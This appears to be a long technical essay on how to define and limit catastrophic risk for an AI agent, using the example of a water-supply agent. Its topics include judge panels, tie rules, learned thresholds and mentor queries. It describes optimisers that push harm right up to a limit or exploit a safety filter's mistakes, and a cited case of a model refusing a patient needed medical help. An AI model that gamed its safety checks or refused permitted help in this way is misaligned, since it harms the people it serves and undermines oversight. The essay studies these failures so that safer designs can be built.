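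Because catastrophes are rare, the probability of one can be well below 50% even when the judges are tied. Suppose four independent judges have the error rates used earlier, so that each misses 20% of catastrophes and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless histories. If 0.5% of histories are catastrophes and the judges split two against two, the probability of a catastrophe is about 5.4%. A tie should then count as a catastrophe if a miss is more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. This calculation gives the designer the kind of justification that Goodin and List ask for, at least when the judges disagree about facts.

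Without such a justification, the argument for treating both verdicts alike is strong. Goodin and List restate Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that simple majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, counts all voters equally, treats both options alike, never turns against an option because it gained votes, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. They add that no rule can give a minority a veto, treat both options alike, and also avoid deadlock whenever one side has more votes. So a panel that lets two judges out of five block a verdict of "safe" has to favour "catastrophe" or accept deadlocks.

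How a panel handles ties can change the conclusion of an experiment. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports how changing a judge model's sampling settings affected its accuracy on 40 items, using three rules to combine the same stored votes. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points under a rule that returned the most common answer, including "tie". It rose by 8.0 points when the rule also resolved even splits between the two candidates, and fell by 4.7 points under a rule that ignored "tie" votes and unreadable answers.

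### What an optimiser does with a limit

The policies so far were fixed before anyone chose a cut-off. But an agent that learns to earn as much reward as a limit allows will adapt to the limit. Suppose the water agent saves money by running the system closer to failure, so that more profitable histories are also more harmful. In the simplest case, a history's reward equals its score, and the agent can produce any mix of scores from 0 to 1.

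Under a chance constraint, at most 1% of histories may score 0.5 or more. The best history below this cut-off scores just under 0.5, and the best one above it scores 1. The agent therefore keeps 99% of histories just below the cut-off and makes the other 1% full catastrophes.

Suppose the limit is an average score of 0.1 and reward equals the score. Every policy that uses up the whole limit then earns the same average reward, whether all its histories score 0.1 or one in ten is a full catastrophe and the rest are harmless. A slight change in the rewards is enough to break the tie. The steady policy earns 0.01 if reward equals the square of the score and 0.32 if it equals the square root, while the catastrophic policy averages 0.1 in both cases.

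Now suppose the average score over the worst 1% of histories (the CVaR) may be at most 0.5. The average over all histories can't exceed the average over the worst ones, so no policy can earn more than 0.5 on average. The agent earns exactly that by making every history score 0.5. If the designer also counts a score of "at least" 0.5 as a catastrophe, this policy has a risk of 100%, but if only scores of "more than" 0.5 count, its risk is zero. The optimiser therefore produces scores exactly at the cut-off, a coincidence that seemed unimportant for a fixed policy.

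Economists have found similar behaviour in models of investors. In *Comparison of various risk measures for an optimal portfolio* (2019), an investor with a limit on value at risk, the financial version of a chance constraint, insures against losses in middling conditions and leaves the worst conditions uninsured. The probability of those worst conditions equals the probability of breach that the limit allows, and the losses in them can be larger than they would be without the limit. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) describes a company that keeps at least the regulatory minimum in most middling conditions and ends with nothing in the worst. In that model the limit still generally makes complete default less likely, so a badly shaped limit can be better than none.

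Trained agents also tend to cause about as much harm as the limit allows. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots on three navigation tasks, with limits of 20, 35 and 40 on the average cost. A standard method given the true costs averaged 20.7, 36.2 and 38.3. Doubling the limit on such a task would probably nearly double the harm.

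The optimiser may also exploit an imperfect judge's mistakes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that sample several answers from a language model, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the one with the highest reward. Suppose one answer in 100 is unsafe, passes the filter and has a higher reward than any safe answer. A system that samples 100 answers will return an unsafe one 63% of the time, and with 500 samples, it will do so 99% of the time.

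In the test on harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers among those returned rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The filter and the sampled answers were the same, so the difference came from how each reward model ranked the unsafe answers that the filter let through. The water derivation also depends on the reward. If running cleanly also earns the most, optimisation doesn't push the policy towards the cut-off.

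### Splitting a lifetime into episodes

A risk limit applies to one history, so a designer can change a policy's lifetime risk by changing the length of each history. Suppose the agent will run the water supply for 30 years, with a 1% limit per history and independent failures.

| Length of one history | Highest possible risk over 30 years | Limit per history that keeps the total at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
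| 30 years | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 26% | 0.033% |
| One month | 97% | 0.0028% |

The figures in the middle column are 1 − 0.99ᵀ for T histories, which assumes that the histories are independent. If instead there is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw that poisons the town every month, the risk is 1% for any one month and also 1% for all 30 years together. Dividing the limit by the number of histories is always safe but may be too strict. Paternain and colleagues similarly divide their limit by the number of steps.

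Dividing the limit doesn't correct for how much of the history the judge sees. A judge might score a month with one short outage at 0.3, but might well score a year of twelve such months above 0.5 if they read it as a single record. Long histories have the opposite problem, because a year with three mass poisonings counts as only one catastrophe.

Limits on averages also add up across episodes. If a limit allows an average score of 0.01 per episode, it allows an average of ten full catastrophes over 1,000 episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its agent tries during learning stays within a limit on expected cost, which is a stronger guarantee than one about the final policy alone. But the paper makes clear that this doesn't guarantee that any particular run stays within the limit. All ten catastrophes in the example could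 happen without breaking the limit on expected cost.

### Cut-offs that the agent has to learn

The designer may not know the right threshold. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. The paper's agent receives noisy readings of each threshold as it acts. It averages the readings from a growing window of recent episodes and calculates a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. A pessimistic version of the method uses the strict end of the margin, and an optimistic version uses the lenient end.

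In the water example, suppose the estimated cut-off is 0.5 with a margin of 0.25. Only R passes a 1% limit at the strict end, 0.25, while all three policies pass at the lenient end, 0.75. With 25 times as many readings, the margin shrinks to 0.05, and at both ends P and R pass and Q fails.

Zuo and He prove that the lost reward and the total violation of the limits grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the total violation is at most about ten times as large, so the violation per episode falls but the total may keep rising. Their total also lets very safe episodes offset unsafe ones, which is reasonable for some harms but not for catastrophes. The method assumes that the readings scatter around a true threshold. If the readings come from A and C, who have different values, more readings only give a more precise average of two opinions.

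Other researchers learn the threshold from people's judgments. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask several people whether a run met a safety requirement, and infer from the split how far it was from the threshold. In the most common model, if a share p of them say that it did, the distance is

ln(p / (1 − p))

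A split of 73% to 27% gives a distance of 1 on the safe side, and an even split puts the run exactly on the threshold. The formula makes sense if people see the same threshold but sometimes misjudge it. If instead 73% have lenient values and 27% have strict ones, the formula measures how popular the lenient view is, and the threshold amounts to a majority vote. The method also needs a large number of judgments. In the theoretical bound, halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term by 256.

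Li and colleagues have people say which of two runs is safer and whether each run is safe. A model uses these answers to learn a cost for every run, with the threshold fixed at zero. The answers show the order of the runs and which side of the threshold each is on, but not how far past it the worst ones are. The standard model therefore tends to set the costs of the worst runs too low. It then underestimates the average cost, just as squaring the judges' scores lowered the averages in the water example, so the agent wrongly appears to be within its limit.

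The proposed remedy is a "dead zone". During training, the cost model must give unsafe runs a cost above a positive number δ instead of just above zero, which pushes their costs up.

| Task and true limit | Standard model | With a dead zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The figures are the average true costs of the trained policies. The agents with a dead zone met all three limits and earned slightly less reward. However, the method assumes labels without errors or inconsistencies, which a divided panel can't provide.

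### When a penalty or a margin helps

A designer might avoid the jump at the cut-off by making the penalty rise steadily, for example from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6. Histories that score 0.49 and 0.51 would then have penalties of 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a cut-off at 0.5 would treat the first as harmless and the second as a catastrophe.

This removes most of the sensitivity if the designer only uses the penalty to compare policies. Take the earlier case in which Q earns 0.05 more reward than R but has an average score 0.013 higher. If the designer multiplies the average score by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the reward, Q is better than R only when the weight is below about 3.8. A small change in the weight can still switch the choice, but near 3.8 the two policies are almost equally good by the designer's own standard. The designer still has to decide how much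 harm a unit of reward can justify in order to set the weight. And if the designer then puts a limit on the average penalty, a small difference in that penalty can again determine whether a policy counts as safe.

Chen and colleagues use a penalty that grows without bound near the limit. Their agent maximises its reward plus η times the logarithm of its distance from the limit, where η is a small positive number. With high probability, every policy it tries during training stays within the limit, provided it starts from a policy known to be safe. In their experiments, a standard method, which adjusts the weight of a penalty for violations, exceeded the limit repeatedly during training but came closer to the best possible reward.

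The position of the limit still matters with the logarithm. If reward equals average harm s and the limit is b, the agent maximises s + η ln(b − s), which is highest at s = b − η. When η is 0.05, the agent settles at an average harm of 0.45 if the limit is 0.5, and at 0.55 if the limit is 0.6.

Margins work in a similar way. Setting the working cut-off at 0.4 when the true one is 0.5 protects against scoring errors of up to 0.1, which works well if the designer knows how large the errors can be. But an optimiser will then settle just below 0.4, and somebody has to choose the margin's width. When Li and colleagues varied the width of their dead zone, 0.1 was too small to correct the costs, 2 made the agent too cautious and 1 worked best. Tightening the limit by hand for the standard model reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance of reward and safety, and in practice nobody would know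 the true limit.

A margin can't settle a disagreement between judges, because the gap between their standards isn't an error with a known size. The designer could require a policy to pass at every cut-off that any judge might defend, say from 0.25 to 0.7, so that the choice within that range makes no difference. But raising a cut-off never increases a policy's risk, so this is the same as requiring the policy to pass at 0.25, and only R passes at that cut-off.

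## Whether caution leaves the agent anything it may do

R passes even the strictest of these cut-offs, but only because the risk limit is 1%. Suppose the town lowers the limit to 0.1% and uses the veto rule. The risks under that rule were 10% for P, 3% for Q and 0.5% for R, so no policy passes. Choosing between them at random doesn't help, because every mixture has a risk of at least 0.5%.

An empty list of permitted policies may be the right answer. A town that won't accept a 0.5% chance of mass poisoning should reject R even if it is the only policy available. But P never poisons anyone, and it fails only because judge C counts short outages as catastrophes. If A and B were the only judges, P would have zero risk and pass.

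### Adding judges to the panel

Let Fⱼ be the set of histories that judge j calls catastrophic. Under the veto rule, a panel of n judges counts every history in F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ as a catastrophe. A new judge can add histories to this set but can't remove any, so for every policy

P(F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ ∪ Fₙ₊₁)

Any policy within the limit after a new judge joins was also within it before, so adding a judge can only shrink the set of safe policies or leave it unchanged.

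Under the unanimity rule, the panel counts as catastrophic only the histories in F₁ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ. A new judge can only remove histories from that set, so every safe policy stays safe and others may become safe. Under the majority rule, new judges can raise or lower a policy's risk. Adding two judges with A's standard reversed the vote on the long outage, which makes Q safe, while adding two with C's standard would raise P's risk from 0 to 10%.

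New judges can only shrink the safe set under the worst-judge rule too, but often by less than under the veto rule, because the worst-judge rule doesn't add together the harms that different judges object to. If a town adds representatives to its panel out of fairness, each newcomer may leave the agent with fewer options under the veto rule, while under unanimity each one makes it harder for anybody's harm to count.

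### Judging outcomes or decisions

The safe set can be empty even with one judge and a generous limit. Christiano assumed that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A reader of his post pointed out that this can't be true if the judge looks only at outcomes. Such a judge would condemn some series of observations, such as a sensor reading of arsenic followed by reports of deaths. If the environment may do anything, it could produce exactly those observations whatever the agent does, and every policy would then have a 100% chance of catastrophe.

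One way to leave the agent a safe policy is to limit what the environment can do. The designer might assume, for example, that in at most 0.05% of years a factory upstream spills a poison that no treatment can remove. A 0.1% limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe then leaves some room for a safe policy, but if spills happen in 0.2% of years, no policy can meet it. The assumption also has to be true, since a policy that is safe in every permitted environment may fail badly in one that the designer excluded.

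The other option is to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes. A second reader replied that Christiano's oracle already does this, because it marks a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision. The first reader worried that the oracle would then cover only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen, which is less than Christiano seemed to promise in the post. One reason to accept this weaker aim is that an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe might spend its time anticipating disasters instead of running the water supply. The two readers agreed that the oracle has to decide when an agent is accountable for a catastrophe, and that Christiano doesn't explain how in the post.

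Judging decisions guarantees a safe policy only if the judge assesses each decision separately and leaves at least one action unmarked at every point in every history. An agent that always takes an unmarked action then never causes a catastrophe by the judge's standard, whatever the environment does. A veto panel can break this guarantee even if every member meets the condition. If one judge condemns adding chlorine and another condemns leaving it out, each would accept some policy, but the panel accepts none. A designer could ask the panel to name an acceptable action in each simulated history before it condemns the others, which would at least expose such conflicts before the agent controls a real valve.

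### Doing nothing

Caution can rule out even doing nothing, because inaction also produces a history that a judge may condemn. In the earlier example, leaving the contaminated main open had a 50% chance of causing a mass poisoning.

In medicine, doing nothing can cause severe harm. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate the benefits and harms of 4,249 possible actions in 100 real cases where a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They then tested AI models on these cases and on altered versions of them. Recommending nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the individual models. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions. Inaction was probably more dangerous in these cases than on an ordinary day, because a doctor had already thought each one worth a specialist's time. But an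 agent that has just detected contamination is in a similar position to those doctors.

Whether a judge detects harm from omissions depends on its instructions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored language models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply of a sedative left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and knows that stopping suddenly may cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded answers, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked.

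Two automated judges graded the answers. The one with the more detailed procedure found harmful omissions in 551 of the answers that both had graded, and the other found none in 477 of those (86.6%). Two physicians who used the second judge's scoring guide agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so the judge was not simply careless. Gringras blames the guide, which gave a refusal at most 1 point out of 4 for omission if it referred the patient to usable help. In 54 of the 60 scenarios, safety rules were deliberately set against the patient's needs, so the 86.6% figure doesn't apply to medical questions in general. But the results suggest that even good judges will miss failures to act unless the definition of "catastrophe" mentions them.

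Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models already includes the instruction never to see an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice".

Stopping is sometimes the safe option. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions. In one, the model was asked to let a delivery person into a building but wasn't told which of several people with the same name was meant. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences raised safety scores by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under this instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Only mentioning that quitting was possible raised the average safety score by 0.17.

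In most tasks of this kind, the danger comes from acting on a wrong guess, and quitting leaves things roughly as they were, so a locked door stays locked. But in some tasks, quitting can allow harm. A patient with ten days of pills left gets worse if nobody acts, and so does a town with a contaminated water main. Quitting is also cruder than asking a question, because it ends the task even when one answer from the user would have made it safe to continue.

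### Asking a mentor

An agent that can neither act safely nor safely do nothing might ask for help. Plaut and colleagues work out how often it would have to ask. At each step t, the agent sees a situation xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent's regret is how far the product of its payoffs falls short of the mentor's:

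regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Here m(xₜ) is the mentor's action. If the mentor has a 0.001% chance of catastrophe per day and the agent has 0.01%, their chances of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 days are about 99% and 90.5%, so the regret is 0.085. The aim is for total regret, not just average regret per step, to approach zero as the run gets longer, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of steps. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

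The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor would do in a similar situation x′ is almost as safe in x as what the mentor would do in x itself:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Even so, their first main result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor on a share of steps that falls toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even when the mentor is certain to avoid one. To be safe, the agent would have to keep asking at a steady rate forever.

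The proof divides situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. A wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent has to guess in about nine sections out of ten and is wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is therefore less than 1 in 50,000.

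The positive result also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known family that a learner could master in an ordinary setting, where mistakes can be repaired. (Formally, the family needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that an adversary can't choose too precisely. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns a family can fit.) Then the regret and the rate of questions fall to zero. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in the family, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy drawn at random according to the weights. It asks for help if the situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action that policy would take. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

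Measuring an agent against a mentor also avoids the problem of an empty safe set, because copying the mentor always gives zero regret. But this doesn't make the agent safe in absolute terms. If the town's engineers have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with zero regret may have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists.

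A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), shows that an agent can be this cautious without losing much reward. It considers a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Under many earlier guarantees, an agent that ended up in Hell would count as successful, since no action there is better than any other. The follow-up compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven does very badly. The paper proves that a more general form of the earlier method earns almost as much reward per step as the mentor in the long run, while still asking for help less and less often.

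However, the agent's questions may take an extremely long time to become rare. If ten numbers are needed to describe each situation, halving the rate of questions takes about 4.4 trillion times as many steps under the main term in the original bound, and about 4.2 million times as many under the follow-up's. The follow-up assumes that the agent can perfectly recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody yet knows how to do, and Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

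### When the mentors disagree

These guarantees can hold for several judges at once, even if the judges disagree. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it behaves the same way whichever payoffs are the true ones. A single run therefore meets the bounds for every payoff function that fits the assumption about similar situations. If A, B and C define catastrophe differently, and their payoffs all fit that assumption, the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor by all three standards. But because the guarantees only compare the agent with the mentor, they offer little reassurance to a judge who thinks the mentor is dangerous.

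Disagreement between mentors is harder to handle, and the follow-up still has only one mentor with one fixed policy. Suppose two engineers share the shifts, and one would close the main in situation x while the other would flush it in an almost identical situation x′. If the agent treats them as a single mentor, the assumption requires closing and flushing to be almost equally safe in x, because the difference can be at most L times a tiny distance. A judge who thinks one of the engineers is making a serious mistake can't accept that. The guarantee therefore holds only when the mentors' disagreements hardly matter for safety.

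The designer could first combine the engineers into one mentor, for example by following the senior one or by having three vote. The theorem then applies if the combined policy is fixed and learnable. But the agent learns to match the combined mentor, so a judge who sides with an outvoted engineer loses the protection. Each vote also takes up several people's time.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner with several experts who are good at different things, like one chess player who knows openings and another who knows endgames. No single expert does well everywhere, so the learner is measured against a chosen way of combining the experts' answers. This fits engineers with different knowledge better than engineers with different values, and somebody still has to choose how to combine their answers. The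 method also assumes that mistakes can be repaired. In the results for a single expert, the bounds on both the learner's mistakes and its questions grow with the number of situations in which the expert is nearly undecided.

There may also be too few mentors to answer every request. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

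Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote help when unsure. He called the episode a failure of operational management, not the cars' software. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews.

Plaut and colleagues limit the total number of questions, but their model has a single agent and a mentor who always answers at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Nine people can answer them all, but if a power cut makes every car ask every two minutes, the company needs 250. The water agent would also be most likely to need its engineers during a flood or a power cut, when they are busiest.

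### Findings on extreme pessimism

An agent with nobody to ask could assume the worst. Cohen and Hutter trace this idea to Heger's 1994 work on agents that maximise their worst possible return. In 2003, Gaskett tested such extreme pessimism and found that it did more harm than good. This is understandable, because if every action has even a small chance of ending in a mass poisoning, every action has the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer careful maintenance to neglect.

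Gaskett proposed a milder version, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it will take the worst available action with probability p and the best one otherwise. Suppose that after flushing the main, the best next action is worth 0.9 and the worst is worth 0, while after closing it they are worth 0.5 and 0.4. If p is 0.1, flushing is worth 0.81 and closing 0.49, so the agent flushes. If p is above 0.5, it closes the main. The designer can therefore adjust the agent's caution by changing p, but has to decide how much pessimism is reasonable.

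Later researchers assumed the worst case only within a margin of error around the estimated probabilities. Cohen and Hutter object that this requires fairly good estimates everywhere, which an agent could get only by experiencing the failures it should avoid. Their own agent instead ignores its least plausible world-models.

Moderate pessimism has worked well in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent trains only on recorded data. Such an agent tends to overrate actions that the data hardly covers, and choosing by a cautious lower estimate of reward corrects for this. The benefits are clearest in small or simple problems, because it is hard to measure the uncertainty in a large neural network's predictions. When an agent learns by acting, however, pessimism may keep it from trying the actions that would show its estimates were too low.

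The most cautious guardrails in the exploding-bandit experiments also blocked nearly everything. Caution had little downside for Redwood's classifier, because a story can nearly always continue in another way, but a water agent facing a contaminated main has only three options.

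## Whether real judges behave as the models assume

The formal definitions assume that judges abstain when a case is unclear, that they disagree most about borderline cases, that their errors are largely independent, and that a score means the same thing from one case to the next. Researchers tested all four assumptions in 2025 and 2026, mostly with AI judges and mostly on ordinary grading tasks.

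### Judges who never say "not sure"

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) studied AI referees in a war game. A player states the odds that an action will succeed, the referee sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine games with the same dice rolls, using a panel of four AI models from different developers as the referee. Each model could answer "not sure", and the threshold for abstaining was a confidence of 0.4. No model abstained in any of the 1,511 rulings. The lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76.

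A stricter threshold would have produced abstentions. If a model's confidence is its probability of being right, and abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, then under Chow's rule it should abstain when its confidence is below 0.8. Confidence averaged 0.76 and was never lower than 0.56, so at least about a sixth of the rulings must have been below 0.8.

Doctors do abstain more as questions get harder. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine AI models mark 19,000 answers as correct or incorrect, or abstain. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the AI models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and two of them never abstained. One of those two, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus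 about as well as a typical physician, but differed from it on about 12% of answers. The two models that abstained most were the least accurate, and their abstention rates depended little on difficulty.

"Abstain" in that study meant that the rater lacked the expertise to judge. A catastrophe judge may abstain for a different reason, because people who know all the facts are divided. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate the two. An AI judge predicts how a group of people would split over a case, and the method treats that prediction as worth a certain number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 70% of people would call the long outage a catastrophe, and the prediction is worth five labels. If four of the first ten people asked say yes, the new estimate is (3.5 + 4) / 15, or 50%. The uncertainty about the next person's answer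 then has two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I

Here m is the estimated split, p is the true split, and H is the entropy, which is larger for more even splits. The first term on the right is the expected division among people, and the second, I, is the judge's uncertainty about p. More labels reduce the second term but can't remove the first.

Lail tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. The judge read a description of each die, and the rolls stood in for people's answers. The method's estimate of ignorance fell from 0.19 to 0.05 as the number of rolls increased to ten per die, while its estimate of division stayed close to the true value. The judge's stated confidence did not indicate how accurate its predictions were. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, although the predictions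 were equally far off in both cases.

The benefit is less clear on real human labels. One test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Sending human labellers the cases with the most estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than sending them the cases with the most total uncertainty, but choosing the cases with the fewest labels so far worked about as well.

Abstaining also helps only if the judge uses what it learns next. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most of the AI safety judges tested kept their verdicts on a large majority of cases after receiving extra context. They changed their verdicts more often on unfamiliar material, which is mildly encouraging, since a catastrophe is likely to be unfamiliar.

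If judges don't abstain, the definitions with a third verdict, "unsure", suffer most. The lower and upper bounds on a policy's risk become equal, so a doubtful figure looks exact. The cautious yes-or-no rule suffers too, because it counts "unsure" as yes, which has no effect if judges never give that answer. A designer can avoid part of this problem by asking judges for a probability and applying the threshold separately, but Lail's results suggest checking that probability against human labels first.

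### Where judges disagree

Epstein expected the panel to be most divided on the hardest cases and measured the gap between its most and least generous members. The panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's in 9.1% of cases with a narrow gap, 10.9% with a medium gap and 10.5% with a wide one. The correlation between gap width and a changed outcome was 0.02.

This is a weak test of whether disagreement marks borderline cases. The rulebook only converts the player's own stated odds into a target, so it doesn't supply a correct answer. If all four models judge a player's odds to be exaggerated, they may depart from the rulebook while agreeing with each other. A different target also changes the outcome only when the die lands between the two targets.

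Kohli found that a panel of nine AI judges matched the human label on 90.9% of the sentence pairs where it was unanimous, but on 63.1% of those where any judge dissented. The judges also tended to disagree more on pairs where people disagreed more, though the correlation was only 0.30.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) examined how far apart two judges' labels were when they disagreed. A person and an AI judge each decided whether a language model had held its position under philosophical pressure, partly given way or fully given way. They chose the same label for 61.8% of 152 answers and neighbouring labels for nearly all the rest. Only 2.6% received opposite labels. If the disagreements were random and the three labels equally common, a third of them would be opposite, so the disagreements seem to cluster near the boundaries. There is much less evidence about disagreement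 between people. Two human labellers both rated only 30 answers, and gave opposite labels to two of them.

Studies of whole records of an agent's behaviour are closer to the catastrophe judge's task. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phones, collected human verdicts on 128 such records and attributes disagreements over success to borderline cases that met most but not all of the criteria. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an agent had respected its safety limits, and agreed on 128 of 160 records. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people agreed on 210 of 216 records. The *LPS-Bench* pair had a written safety criterion for each case, which may explain much of the difference in agreement, although the tasks and labellers differed too. For a catastrophe, such a criterion would have to specify whether endangering two dialysis patients is enough, so whoever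 writes it would face the same dispute.

Some disagreement comes from unclear questions. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), six AI judges made 1,248 decisions about citations and disagreed on 378. Of those, 44% had a single dissenter and 12% were evenly split. The judges most often disagreed about a source's relevance when it was on the right topic but contradicted the claim, because the instructions didn't clearly separate relevance from support. A catastrophe panel would face a similar problem with a history that is mild by total illness but severe for the frail.

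Some disagreement is also just noise. When Epstein ran the same model twice and let it set the target freely, 14% to 16% of outcomes changed. When the model started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, 3% to 6% changed. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro under the free method changed 17.5% of outcomes, but the two models' inconsistency alone would change 14.7%. A designer should therefore run each judge twice before treating a disagreement between judges as a conflict of values.

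If judges don't disagree mainly about borderline histories, a panel that answers "undetermined" whenever it splits will abstain on the wrong histories. This is a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues' method, which uses how evenly people split to calculate a run's distance from the safety threshold. Worst-judge rules don't depend on where judges disagree, but they are easier to accept if the disagreement is mainly about borderline histories, because the extra histories they condemn are then at least doubtful.

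Assuming one right answer for every doubtful case also makes it harder to choose a good judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the usual checks selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several right answers.

### Shared mistakes

The independence assumption does badly in every study here. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

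n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues both use this formula, and so does *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes AI judges that check product labels for online shops.

| Study and task | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
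| Hossain and colleagues, ten judges from small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three models, safety questions | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent.

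The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on about 92% of ordinary comparisons. Their mistakes overlapped heavily, even though the models came from three different companies. On safety questions, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%. A panel that added weaker open models to a larger group of leading ones provided more independent information. Its vote was more accurate on safety questions, at 71.3%, but less accurate than the three leading models' vote on ordinary comparisons.

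It is unclear how much it helps to choose judges from different model families. *SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found almost no difference, and the three most similar pairs of judges came from different families.

People may do better than the AI panel. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the AI panel's figure. However, the estimate comes from drawing labels at random from a large pool, so it doesn't include mistakes that real panel members share because they know one another or read the same misleading log. The answers counted as correct were also the majority view of that pool.

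For two judges who each miss a share p of catastrophes, the chance that both miss one is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

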